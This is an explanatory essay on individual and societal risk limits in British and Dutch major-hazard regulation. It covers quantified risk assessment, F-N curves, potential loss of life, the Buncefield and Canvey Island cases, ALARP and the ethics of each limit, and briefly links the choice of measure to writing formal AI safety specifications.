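# Individual and societal risk limits in major-hazard regulation, and what they imply for formal AI safety specifications

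## What do individual risk and societal risk measure?

A major hazard is an activity in which one accident could kill many people, on or off the site. The standard example is storing chlorine or petrol in bulk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, also lists pipelines, offshore oil platforms and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens as places where an accident could harm many people.

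Regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere use two measures to judge whether a hazardous activity is safe enough. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the activity kills a person at a stated place or with a stated pattern of life. Societal risk is the relation between the number of people an accident kills and how often such accidents are likely to happen. The Dutch term for societal risk is *groepsrisico*, or group risk, and the glossary in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* lists the two names as synonyms. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* links individual risk to fairness in how harm is distributed across a population, and societal risk to an activity's total effect and to very large accidents. The choice between the measures also matters for artificial intelligence, because some researchers hope to prove mathematically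 that an AI system meets a written safety specification, and whoever writes the specification has to decide what to count.

The Buncefield oil depot at Hemel Hempstead, in southern England, shows how the people around a site matter to its risk. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), few houses and no commercial buildings stood close to the depot when it opened, some forty years earlier. Homes and businesses then grew up around it while the depot got busier. On 11 December 2005 it exploded, injuring more than 40 people and costing about £1 billion, by the later inquiry's estimate. Nobody died, in part because the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, when the offices next door were nearly empty.

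*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the main public statement of how the British regulator HSE makes its decisions, distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is the potential for harm in a thing's properties, and a risk is the chance that someone or something people value will suffer a specified harm from that hazard. A full chlorine tank is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is much greater beside the school.

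### From a list of leaks to a number of deaths

Individual risk and societal risk are both calculated in a quantified risk assessment (QRA), which estimates deaths per year from the ways a dangerous substance could escape. The analyst first records which substances the site holds, how much of each, and where. The analyst then lists the ways they might escape because, as the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board pointed out, fuel can do no harm while it stays in its tank.

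Analysts cannot model every possible hole in every vessel, so they pick a few releases to represent the rest. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer et al., 2013) describes the method that Dutch law then required. For a storage tank, the method used three releases: the whole contents at once, the whole contents over ten minutes, and a leak through a hole 10 millimetres wide. For a pipeline, it often used only one, a complete rupture.

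Each release then gets a frequency, the number of times a year it is likely to happen. Tanks fail so rarely that a single site has almost no failure record, so analysts use a general failure rate from similar equipment or rely on expert judgement. The Dutch method even used a single failure frequency for all types of pressure vessel.

Computer models then estimate how far a gas cloud drifts before it thins out, how much heat a fire gives off at a given distance, or how strong a blast is when it reaches a wall. Much of the outcome depends on circumstances that analysts cannot know in advance, such as the wind direction or whether a flammable cloud ignites. They usually split each release into branches, one for each combination of circumstances, and assign each branch a probability.

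For each point on the map, the model calculates a dose, such as a certain amount of chlorine for a certain number of minutes, or a certain amount of heat. A formula then converts the dose into the chance that an unprotected person standing there would die. British planning advice has long used the chance of a "dangerous dose or worse", where the general practice is to use the chance of death. The two countries' figures for individual risk are therefore not directly comparable.

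The calculation so far does not depend on whether anyone lives nearby. To get a number of deaths, the analyst lays a map of the population over the map of lethality and adds up the expected deaths. People move about, so the number depends on when the accident happens, as the Sunday morning explosion at Buncefield shows. *Societal Risk Assessment* (Pattenden, 2011) deals with military explosives stores, where there are many possible explosions and many groups of people, and both change over time. Pattenden gets an accurate result by dividing the period into parts and analysing each one separately.

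What remains at the end is a long list of pairs. Each pair gives the yearly frequency of one outcome, *f*, and the number of deaths in it, *n*. Not every site goes through all of this. The Dutch rules gave filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas a table of fixed safety distances and kept the full calculation for larger or more complicated sites. British operators have often been reluctant to pay for a full QRA, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for its own inspectors that it has since withdrawn, describes two quicker methods for a rough estimate. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, the British rules for such sites.)

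### Individual risk, and whose risk it is

To find the individual risk at a spot, the analyst takes each release, multiplies its yearly frequency by the chance that it kills a person at that spot, and adds up the products:

IR(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the frequency of release *i*, and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that release *i*, with all its branches for wind and ignition, kills someone at point *x*. The result is a probability per year. Uijt de Haag and colleagues define it as the probability that an unprotected person dies in one year from an accident with dangerous substances, and add that it is usually expressed as a frequency. For events this rare, the two are nearly equal. An event that happens on average once in 10,000 years has a 0.99995 in 10,000 chance of happening at least once in any given year.

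Teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) distinguishes two measures that are both called "individual risk". *Localized individual risk* is the probability that an average unprotected person, permanently present at one place, dies there in a year. *Individual risk per annum* is the yearly risk to a specific or hypothetical person who spends some hours at home and others away. Analysts draw the localized version on a map as contours around the site. It depends only on location, so an empty field has the same value as a school would at the same spot.

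The two versions can differ a good deal for the same address. Suppose the localized risk at a house is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a woman who lives there spends 14 hours a day at home and the rest well out of range. If an accident is equally likely at any hour, her own risk is about 0.58 in 10,000 a year. Her housebound neighbour faces the full 1 in 10,000.

HSE regulates the risks of real people like these two only in special cases. Otherwise it uses a hypothetical person with some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, or someone who lives at a fixed point or follows an assumed routine. For long-term exposure to chemicals at work, the hypothetical person is in good health and works exactly forty hours a week.

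HSE gives three reasons. British courts have read the law as covering the possibility of danger, so the regulator can act before anyone is exposed to it. Assessing everyone near a site separately would be expensive, since people differ in age, health and habits. It would also be hard to draw general conclusions from the results.

If the law looked only at actual people, an employer could keep each worker's risk low by dismissing and replacing workers every few weeks, though the job would be as dangerous as ever. This doesn't work when the limit applies to a hypothetical person who stays in the job for a fixed time. Members of the public can also compare their own circumstances with those of the hypothetical person to work out whether they run more or less risk.

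One hypothetical person is seldom enough to assess individual risk. HSE's example for nuclear plants uses three, each living in the way that would bring the highest realistic dose from one source. The first is a child who is always in the nearest house. The second regularly eats the largest plausible quantity of whichever local food the plant's discharges affect most. The third stays at the worst spot for the whole of an accidental release, in the worst weather. The inspector must check afterwards that real people fall within these profiles. If some do not, and the precautions designed for the hypothetical people would fail to protect them, HSE may ask for stricter precautions.

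### Societal risk, the F-N curve and potential loss of life

Individual risk concerns one person at a time, and the number of other people who would die in the same accident does not enter into it. Societal risk keeps that number. Since it is a relation between two quantities, the natural way to show it is a graph, and the standard graph is the F-N curve. On the horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N. On the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people *or more*. In terms of the list that the QRA produces:

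F(N) = the sum of *f*ᵢ over every outcome with *n*ᵢ ≥ N

Capital F is a cumulative frequency, whereas small *f* usually means the frequency of one outcome with a specific number of deaths. Definitions of F also differ on whether to include accidents that kill exactly N people. Pattenden uses "N or more", which is the common form, but the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's glossary uses "more than a certain number". For a site whose second-worst accident kills exactly ten people, the two definitions give different values at N = 10, and the gap can be large.

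When a whole curve is awkward to use, analysts reduce it to a single figure, the potential loss of life (PLL). This is the expected number of deaths per year, calculated by multiplying each outcome's frequency by its number of deaths and adding the results.

PLL = Σ *f*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ

HSE also calls it the expectation value. It can equally come from the other direction, by adding up the individual risks of everyone in range. For a workplace where *n* people all run the same risk, NTNU gives it as *n* times the individual risk, so that fifty workers with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each have a PLL of 5 in 10,000. Where risk and population both vary from place to place, Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, multiply the individual risk at each point by the density of people there and integrate over the area:

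PLL = ∬ IR(*x*, *y*) × *m*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

with *m* for the population density. These are only the best-known measures. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* covers about 25, including some for economic damage.

### Three accidents at one site

Suppose a site has a single chlorine tank with three possible releases. Each release spreads evenly in every direction and kills everyone it reaches, and the residents never leave home. One person lives in the nearest house, which all three releases reach. Nine more people live a little further away, within reach of the two larger releases. Another ninety live further away still, and only the largest release reaches them.

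| Release | Frequency per year | Deaths | F(N) at that number of deaths | Contribution to PLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.11 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Release over ten minutes | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Whole tank at once | 1 in a million | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

All three releases kill at least one person, so F(1) is the sum of their frequencies, 1.11 in 10,000. The two larger releases kill at least ten, so F(10) is 1.1 in 100,000. Only the loss of the whole tank kills a hundred, so F(100) is the frequency of that release, 1 in a million. (On the Danish definition, the value at ten would also be 1 in a million, because only one release kills *more* than ten.) The PLL is 3 in 10,000, or one death in about 3,300 years. Each release contributes equally to the PLL, because every tenfold rise in deaths comes with a tenfold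 fall in frequency.

The individual risks come from the same three frequencies. The person in the nearest house can die in any of the releases and has an individual risk of 1.11 in 10,000 a year. Each of the nine neighbours has a risk of 1.1 in 100,000, and each of the other ninety residents, whom only the largest release reaches, has a risk of 1 in a million. The total is 1.11 in 10,000 for the first person, 0.99 in 10,000 for the nine together and 0.9 in 10,000 for the ninety, which add up to 3 in 10,000, the same PLL as before.

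The curve descends in steps from left to right. It starts at 1.11 in 10,000 at N = 1, drops immediately after to 1.1 in 100,000, and stays level up to N = 10. It then drops to 1 in a million and stays level up to N = 100, where it ends because no release on the list kills more people. HSE calls this largest N "Nmax", the maximum potential fatalities. The curve can never rise, because any accident that kills a hundred people also counts among those that kill ten or more. A real QRA has hundreds or thousands of outcomes instead of three, so the steps are small and the line looks smooth.

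Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On linear axes, the curve for rare, large accidents would be too close to the bottom to read. Logarithmic axes also show a constant trade-off between deaths and frequency as a straight line. The three corners of the steps here lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of −1, where ten times as many deaths corresponds to a tenth of the frequency.

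The curve's height at 10 deaths is the frequency of all accidents with ten or more deaths, which people easily mistake for the frequency of accidents with exactly ten. The frequency of the ten-death accident is the size of the drop at that point, which is 1.1 in 100,000 less 0.1 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000. The left end of the curve gives the frequency of fatal accidents of any size. A regulator can limit societal risk by drawing a criterion line on the same graph, which the site's curve should not cross. The line is defined by a point it passes through, its slope, and the smallest number of deaths at which it applies. A curve may lie well below the line for most of its length and still cross it at one step.

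### What regulators do with the numbers

A site must meet a limit value, but an authority that gives its reasons may let a site exceed a guide value. When Uijt de Haag and colleagues wrote, Dutch law set a limit value for individual risk. It allowed no houses or schools where the localized risk was above 1 in a million a year, which is the level at the homes of the ninety outlying residents in the example. The law set no limit value for societal risk, but the local authority had to weigh that risk against the benefits of the activity.

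Britain also requires operators to reduce risk after a site has met its limits. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed for a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. HSE applies it chiefly in the middle of three regions of risk. HSE regards risk in the region above as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. It usually asks for no further reduction in the region below, though operators there must still take any reasonably practicable measure that is available.

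This test can be done numerically using PLL. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At the imaginary chlorine site, a device that removed the risk entirely would save 3 deaths in 10,000 years of operation, worth £495 a year. If the operator only had to break even, it would need to spend no more than that. Gross disproportion raises the limit. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested upper factor of ten for risks close to intolerable, which would bring it to £4,950 a year. HSE said it was unclear how the factor should grow with the risk. The operator may also have to count the clean-up costs and plant damage that the device would prevent, and at a depot like Buncefield these could be far larger than the value of the lives saved.

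### Societal risk is narrower than societal concern

HSE uses a similar term, *societal concern*, for something much broader than societal risk. It covers any hazard that could, if the worst happened, provoke a social and political response and damage the institutions meant to protect people, including Parliament and the government of the day. Societal risk is the part of this concern that comes from accidents with many deaths. Other sources are hazards whose danger people find hard to judge for themselves, hazards that fall on children or other vulnerable groups, and hazards whose benefits go to one group while another group, or a later generation, bears the risk. HSE's examples include nuclear power, rail travel and the genetic modification of organisms.

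Loss of trust is a large part of societal concern. After a disaster, the public may lose confidence in the operator, the regulator and the government, and HSE thinks this can happen even if the precautions were very good and the accident was extremely unlikely. An F-N curve doesn't measure loss of trust or public outcry. HSE concedes that such reactions are harder to quantify than deaths, and its only numerical criteria are for risks of death.

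Domestic gas shows that the difference matters in practice. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 members of the British public each year, which is below the 1 in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE was still concerned because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on their heating systems and endangering their tenants, often young people. The number of deaths in any one accident was not the concern. HSE gave the landlords' conduct more weight than the low average risk, and responded with enforcement against offenders and a publicity campaign for annual checks.

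## Why can neither measure stand in for the other?

PLL combines how often accidents happen with how many people they kill. Three imaginary sites with the same PLL show what a regulator would miss by using that figure alone.

At site P, the only possible accident has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and kills both residents of a farmhouse. At site Q, the only possible accident has a frequency of 1 in a million a year and kills all 200 people in a village. Site R has 200 scattered cottages, each with one occupant and its own gas tank. Each tank has a 1 in a million chance of exploding each year, which would kill only that cottage's occupant. All three sites have a PLL of 2 in 10,000, or one death every 5,000 years on average.

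| | P: farmhouse | Q: village | R: separate cottages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLL per year | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| F(1) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in 10,000 |
| F(2) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| F(200) | 0 | 1 in a million | 0 |

Individual risk distinguishes P from Q and R, because each resident of the farmhouse faces a hundred times the risk of anyone at Q or R. It can't distinguish Q from R, because a villager and a cottager have the same chance of dying in any year. But the villagers would all die together, and only the F-N curve shows this. Q's curve is flat at 1 in a million out to 200 deaths, while R's stops at one death.

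The three sites get different verdicts under the Dutch criteria, which TU Delft gives as an individual limit of 1 in a million a year and a societal line of 1 in 1,000 divided by N². P exceeds the individual limit by a factor of 100 but stays below the societal line. Q just meets the individual limit, but its F(200) is 40 times higher than the line allows. R passes both tests. A regulator who looked only at PLL would have to treat all three sites alike.

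### The same deaths, added up in two directions

Imagine a grid with a row for every accident and a column for every person. Each cell holds the accident's yearly frequency multiplied by the chance that it kills that person. A column then adds up to one person's individual risk. A row adds up to the accident's frequency multiplied by the number of people it kills on average. The grand total is the PLL, and it comes out the same whether the analyst adds up the rows first or the columns:

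PLL = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*n*ᵢ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ) = Σₖ (Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢₖ) = Σₖ IRₖ

Here *i* indexes accidents, *k* indexes people, and *p*ᵢₖ is the chance that accident *i* kills person *k*. The middle step only changes the order of addition, so summing everyone's individual risk gives the same PLL as summing over accidents.

The grid for site Q has one row and 200 columns, with 1 in a million in every cell. The grid for site R has 200 rows and 200 columns, with 1 in a million down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The column totals, which are the individual risks, are identical, so any calculation that uses only individual risks gives the same result for both sites. The grids differ only in their rows, which show who would die in the same accident.

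PLL is also the sum of all the heights of the F-N curve:

PLL = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident that kills *n* people counts towards each of F(1) to F(*n*), so it adds *n* times its frequency to the sum, the same amount it adds to the PLL. At P the sum has two terms of 1 in 10,000, at Q it has 200 terms of 1 in a million, and at R it has one term of 2 in 10,000.

Gexcon's *Societal Risk*, a guide to risk software, describes this geometrically, with the PLL as the area under the curve. *Flood risk analysis* gives the same result for money, with expected damage as the area under a flood damage curve. But the area must be measured on linear axes. On the usual logarithmic graph, the low stretch on the right looks negligible even when it contains a good share of the deaths.

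The chlorine tank in the previous section makes the two measures look more alike than they are. Listed from highest to lowest, the individual risks of its hundred residents are the same numbers as the heights of its F-N curve from N = 1 to N = 100. The numbers match because every release spreads evenly, so an accident that reaches a distant house kills everybody closer in. The tenth most exposed person therefore dies in exactly those accidents that kill ten or more. Real gas clouds drift downwind, and accidents happen in different parts of a site, so the two lists differ.

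### Building houses beside a plant

Suppose a developer builds homes for 900 people in the outer ring of the chlorine site, where only the loss of the whole tank can reach them. Localized individual risk depends only on location, so the new homes don't change it anywhere on the map. Each newcomer faces a risk of 1 in a million a year, the same as the ninety people already living there. But the loss of the whole tank now kills 1,000 people instead of 100. The F-N curve, which used to end at 100 deaths, now runs flat at 1 in a million a year from there to 1,000. The PLL rises from 3 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000, or from one death in about 3,300 years to one in about 830.

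If the developer applied for permission in nine stages of 100 people each, an authority that tested only individual risk would have no more reason to refuse the last stage than the first.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found a similar weakness in British planning. Authorities received advice on each application as it arose, and the system could not account for the total population near a site. The Board wanted planning decisions to consider societal risk so that the cumulative effect of approvals would be visible. It added that societal risk can be the main reason for further precautions at a site where individual risk is low. Justin McCracken, HSE's deputy chief executive, similarly said in a press notice carried by Wired-Gov that the risks to individuals were "no higher than they were before", but that planners and site managers should still use the data on societal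 risk.

More people at risk doesn't always mean bigger accidents. In an example from a TU Delft textbook, a car has a technical fault that gives each driver a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed per year. On average, the fault kills one person every hundred years if 1,000 people buy the car, and 100 people every year if ten million buy it, though each driver's risk is the same. The textbook uses this to show that a society may reject a total that each driver would accept. But selling more cars causes more small accidents, as in case R, which raises the left end of the F-N curve, while building houses around the chlorine tank can make a single accident deadlier, as in case Q, which extends the curve to the right.

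### What one limit guarantees about the other

The two measures are not wholly unconnected, because both add up to the PLL. Suppose that M people live around a site and that none of them has an individual risk above *a*. The PLL is then at most M × *a*. The F-N curve never rises, so each of the heights F(1), F(2), … F(*n*) is at least as great as F(*n*), and together they cannot exceed the PLL. That gives *n* × F(*n*) ≤ PLL ≤ M × *a*, or:

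F(*n*) ≤ M × *a* ÷ *n*

An individual limit therefore caps the frequency of large accidents, but the cap rises with the number of people nearby. HSE's limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if it happens more often than 1 in 5,000 a year. If 100 people live near the site, meeting the individual limit guarantees that the societal criterion is met too. If 10,000 people live there, it guarantees only that such an accident happens no more than once in 50 years on average.

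The ceiling can also be reached. Suppose a toxic release has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the wind is equally likely to carry the cloud in any of ten directions. A hundred people live in each direction, and the cloud kills everyone in its path. Each of the 1,000 residents has an individual risk of 1 in a million a year, because there is a 1 in 10 chance that the wind blows towards them. An accident with 100 deaths is ten times as frequent, at 1 in 100,000 a year, because a hundred people are downwind whichever way the wind blows. This equals the ceiling given by the formula, 1,000 × 1 in a million ÷ 100.

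Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues use a map in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* to show that the area that one accident affects can differ considerably from the area inside a risk contour. They conclude that a limit on individual risk cannot by itself prevent accidents with many deaths from happening too often.

A societal line protects individuals even less. Nobody's individual risk can be higher than F(1), the frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, so a criterion line caps individual risk only at its value for N = 1. HSE's criterion is a single point at 50 deaths. Extended to one death at a slope of −1, it would allow a frequency of 1 in 100 a year, 100 times the British limit for a member of the public. The Dutch line, at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death, is 1,000 times the Dutch individual limit. A line that starts at ten deaths does not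 limit the risk to someone who would die alone.

A regulator could in principle make one limit strict enough to do both jobs, but the side effects would be severe. For the F-N line to hold everyone's risk to 1 in a million, it would have to pass through 1 in a million at N = 1. Site R would then fail by a factor of 200, though nobody there has a risk above 1 in a million and no accident there can kill more than one person. A PLL cap of 1 in a million would also exclude R. Now suppose the regulator relies on the individual limit instead, and 10,000 people live near a plant. To ensure that accidents with 100 deaths stay below the Dutch line, which is 1 in 10 million at N = 100, the individual limit would have to be 1 in a billion a year, a thousand times stricter than the present one.

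Which limit matters more in practice depends on how many people one accident could kill. TU Delft works this out for Dutch polders, areas of low-lying land behind dikes, on the assumption that a flood kills one in ten of the people exposed. An individual limit of 1 in 100,000 then allows one flood in 10,000 years, whether the polder holds a village or a city. The societal line in the example allows a frequency of 0.11 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so it tightens quickly as the polder fills up. The two are equally strict at about 33 deaths. Below that the individual limit is the stricter, and above it the societal line is. (The textbook adds an economic criterion, which is the strictest of the three over part of the range.)

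### Fairness to a person, and the cost of a disaster

The arithmetic shows that the two limits are separate, but not that a regulator should care about both. The usual argument for using both is that each addresses a different kind of objection to a risk.

HSE sorts regulators' tests into equity-based, utility-based and technology-based criteria. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice it usually becomes a limit on the risk anyone may be exposed to, whatever the benefits to others. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the value of the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances.

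HSE thinks none of the three approaches, based on equity, utility and technology, works everywhere. Equity-based limits often lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which overstates the risk and wastes money. Utility-based tests set no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear. Technology-based rules, if taken literally, would require furniture workshops to install the clean-room equipment used in medicine factories. HSE's framework therefore relies mainly on equity where risk is very high and on utility below that level, and uses technological standards as a supplement throughout.

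The individual limit expresses the equity criterion as a number. The two people in the farmhouse at P may get nothing from the plant, yet they face a hundred times the risk that anyone at Q or R does. A low PLL does not answer their complaint, because the total for two people will always be small. Ash, in *Energy Supply, Risk and Justice*, argues that people judge a risk partly by who carries it and who benefits, and cites 1969 research which found that the public tolerates about a thousand times less imposed risk than voluntary risk.

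According to HSE, high individual risks nearly always cause wider concern, but a hazard that puts little risk on any one person can still be unacceptable because of the total risk across the population. The public may notice that total only after something like a railway disaster. HSE also says its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better.

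In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch policy for industrial and flood risks, Jongejan (2008) gives a reason for limiting large accidents in particular, using an example from *The Simpsons*. Homer Simpson lives next to Mr Burns's power plant, and the two might bargain over how much Mr Burns spends on safety. The other residents of Springfield worry about Homer but have no part in the deal. Their worry is a real harm, and a bargain that suits both men ignores it, so the plant is more dangerous than the town as a whole would want. Jongejan concludes that without societal limits the probability of large accidents would probably be too high. For instance, an accident at a filling station that sells liquefied petroleum gas would probably cause worry throughout the Netherlands, and neither the station's owner nor its neighbours would have allowed for this.

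The argument proves less than Jongejan needs. Homer is only one possible victim, so the story would equally justify stricter limits on risks to single people. Justifying a separate limit on large accidents requires the further premise that outsiders suffer much more from one accident with 200 deaths than from 200 accidents with one death each.

There is some evidence for the premise. Jonkman and colleagues observe that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed while one large accident can shock a nation, and they cite surveys in which the potential for catastrophe helps to explain how people perceive a risk. Jongejan cites the view that large accidents do increasing damage to a community's ability to function. But the number of deaths is an imperfect guide to the public reaction. The Buncefield explosion killed nobody, yet the Buncefield Board described an intense public response to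 the wrecked homes and businesses and the interrupted fuel supply. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast, in 1993, the government licensed adventure centres, although by HSE's account the historical risk of death was low. HSE attributed the licensing to the very high standard of care that the public expects of organisations responsible for young people.

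If the individual limit is about fairness and the societal limit is about cost, regulators should apply them differently. The individual limit should then be the same for everyone. Jongejan argues that the societal limit should vary between sites, since making one site safer may cost far more than making another equally safe, and that requiring the same societal limit everywhere confuses equity with efficiency.

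The thesis illustrates this with two routes for dangerous goods, each 25 kilometres long. Every kilometre of the first route just meets the Dutch societal line. On the second, one kilometre exceeds the line by a factor of five and the other 24 carry very little risk. The per-kilometre test rejects the second route, even though its total societal risk is about a fifth of the first's. Residents along the kilometre that exceeds the line may still have a grievance about their own exposure, but an individual limit is the right test for that.

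Jongejan's preferred alternative is a national budget for societal risk, divided according to the cost of reducing risk at each place. Because that cost is hard to estimate, the thesis offers a simpler rule that bases each route's share on the quantity of dangerous goods it carries. Jongejan admits that the rule lacks scientific rigour and hopes mainly to start a debate.

### Would expected deaths weighed against cost be enough?

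A utilitarian can object to both limits. On this view, a death is equally bad whoever dies and however many others die at the same time, so a regulator should estimate the PLL, put a monetary value on it and spend money wherever it saves the most lives. At the £1.65 million per life that HSE used in 2008, removing the risk at any one of the sites P, Q and R is worth £330 a year. If £3,000 a year is spent to remove the risk at Q because 200 deaths at once would be dreadful, that money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

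Dutch practice hasn't treated large disasters consistently. Jongejan reports that the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences counted every death the same, however many people died in the flood, while the policy for chemical sites gave extra weight to large accidents.

The reply in defence of the individual limit is that a sum of expected deaths leaves out the relation between those who take a risk and those who bear it. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) describes a polluting factory in Sweden. The economic gain to the whole population may exceed the total harm to health, but the neighbours carry the entire health risk and receive a small share of the gain. If only the totals count, a large enough advantage to some people justifies any risk to others. Hansson contrasts this with mainstream economics, which doesn't let one person's gain outweigh another's loss without consent.

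Hansson proposes that each person has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something stronger overrides it. Barring exceptional cases, others may override it only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. A numerical limit is much less demanding. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a company can impose any smaller risk on its neighbours without showing that they benefit, though in Britain it must still do what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. An individual limit therefore rules out only the largest risks that Hansson objects to.

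Jongejan, whose thesis rests on a utilitarian ethic, also offers a reply that a utilitarian can accept. People may dislike a very high personal risk far out of proportion to its size. If, for illustration, the distress a risk causes grows with its square, the total distress at P is a hundred times that at Q or R, though all three have the same PLL. A cap on individual exposure then becomes a practical way to raise total welfare.

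Jongejan notes that this justifies a legal limit only if people would otherwise face such exposures, and that experts disagree about whether they would. Some think industry standards keep individual risks very low anyway, while others expect those risks would rise sharply without the limit. If the first group is right, the individual limit is useful mainly because officials can draw it on a map and enforce it, which indirectly holds down societal risk.

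The societal limit is harder to defend against the utilitarian, because Q and R differ only in how the deaths are grouped. One answer is to keep a single figure but make it sensitive to grouping. TU Delft describes a proposal from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, meant for risks at the national level, that adds three times the standard deviation of yearly deaths to the expected number. The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly number varies around its average. Applied to the imaginary sites, this gives about 0.06 for P, 0.6 for Q and 0.04 for R, which clearly picks out the village. But the farmhouse scores almost the same as the cottages, so a regulator would still need an individual limit to protect the two people in the farmhouse.

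A separate societal limit would be unnecessary if the anxiety and disruption that follow a disaster could be reliably priced and added to the cost of the accident, as a utilitarian might prefer. Jongejan doubts that they can, because valuing the effects of large accidents on social life is so complicated. Jongejan regards the F-N line as a rough practical tool for balancing the risk of large accidents against other interests, and finds its usual shape hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

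## How did Britain come to set both limits, and how does it apply them?

HSE set Britain's limits on individual risk by comparing industrial hazards with the risks people already run at work, at home and on the roads. It took its societal criterion from a single case, Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary, where ministers had judged the risk from a group of hazardous installations tolerable.

The history starts with an explosion at a chemical plant near Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, which killed 28 people in June 1974. The government then appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, the committee accepted that nobody could clear all the land around such sites. It aimed overall "to reduce the number of people at risk", and thought it wise "to avoid a substantial growth in population" near existing plants. HSE says the committee's principles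 still govern its planning policy. Both aims concern how many people live near a site, which individual risk does not measure.

### Canvey Island

HSE studied what a major accident at the Canvey installations could do to people living nearby, and reported in 1978 and 1981. The work led to safety improvements. HSE calculated that these improvements had cut the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

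The ministers had to decide whether the estimated risk from one existing industrial area, after improvements, was acceptable. They were not setting a limit for the whole country, and they might have given the same answer if the improvements had reduced the risk slightly more or slightly less.

### Two nuclear inquiries and the limits on individual risk

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to judge. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a further inquiry by Michael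 Barnes into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

HSE deliberately chose the word *tolerable* over *acceptable*, because accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to fall further where possible.

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that people in dangerous jobs already accepted. The highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE therefore took 1 in 1,000 a year as the dividing line between what is just tolerable over a large part of a working life and what is not.

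It set the limit for members of the public at a tenth of that, 1 in 10,000 a year, and noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, below which a risk is broadly acceptable, is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. That is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't worry most people or change how they behave.

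The comparison with traffic is less reassuring than it seems, because people tolerate imposed risks much less readily than chosen ones, and a family living beside a chemical plant has mostly not chosen its risk. The limit of 1 in 10,000 makes more sense as a ceiling, with the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP) providing most of the protection below it.

Barnes wanted stricter figures, including a maximum average risk to workers at a plant of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make that a limit because an operator could change the average by including or leaving out contractors and staff who never go near the radiation. Barnes also proposed 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, on the grounds that they could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in every industry.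 So the British figures for individual risk reflect both what engineers can achieve and how much risk a person may fairly be asked to bear.

HSE had more trouble setting a limit for societal risk. It wanted a single measure of the total harm from every possible accident, including contaminated land and illness in later generations, but no such measure existed. It looked instead at large risks that the country already tolerated, such as Canvey and the Thames Barrier, whose specification allowed a freak tide to overtop it less than once in 1,000 years. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster it had little choice but to risk, and that the aim should be 1 in 5,000 or lower.

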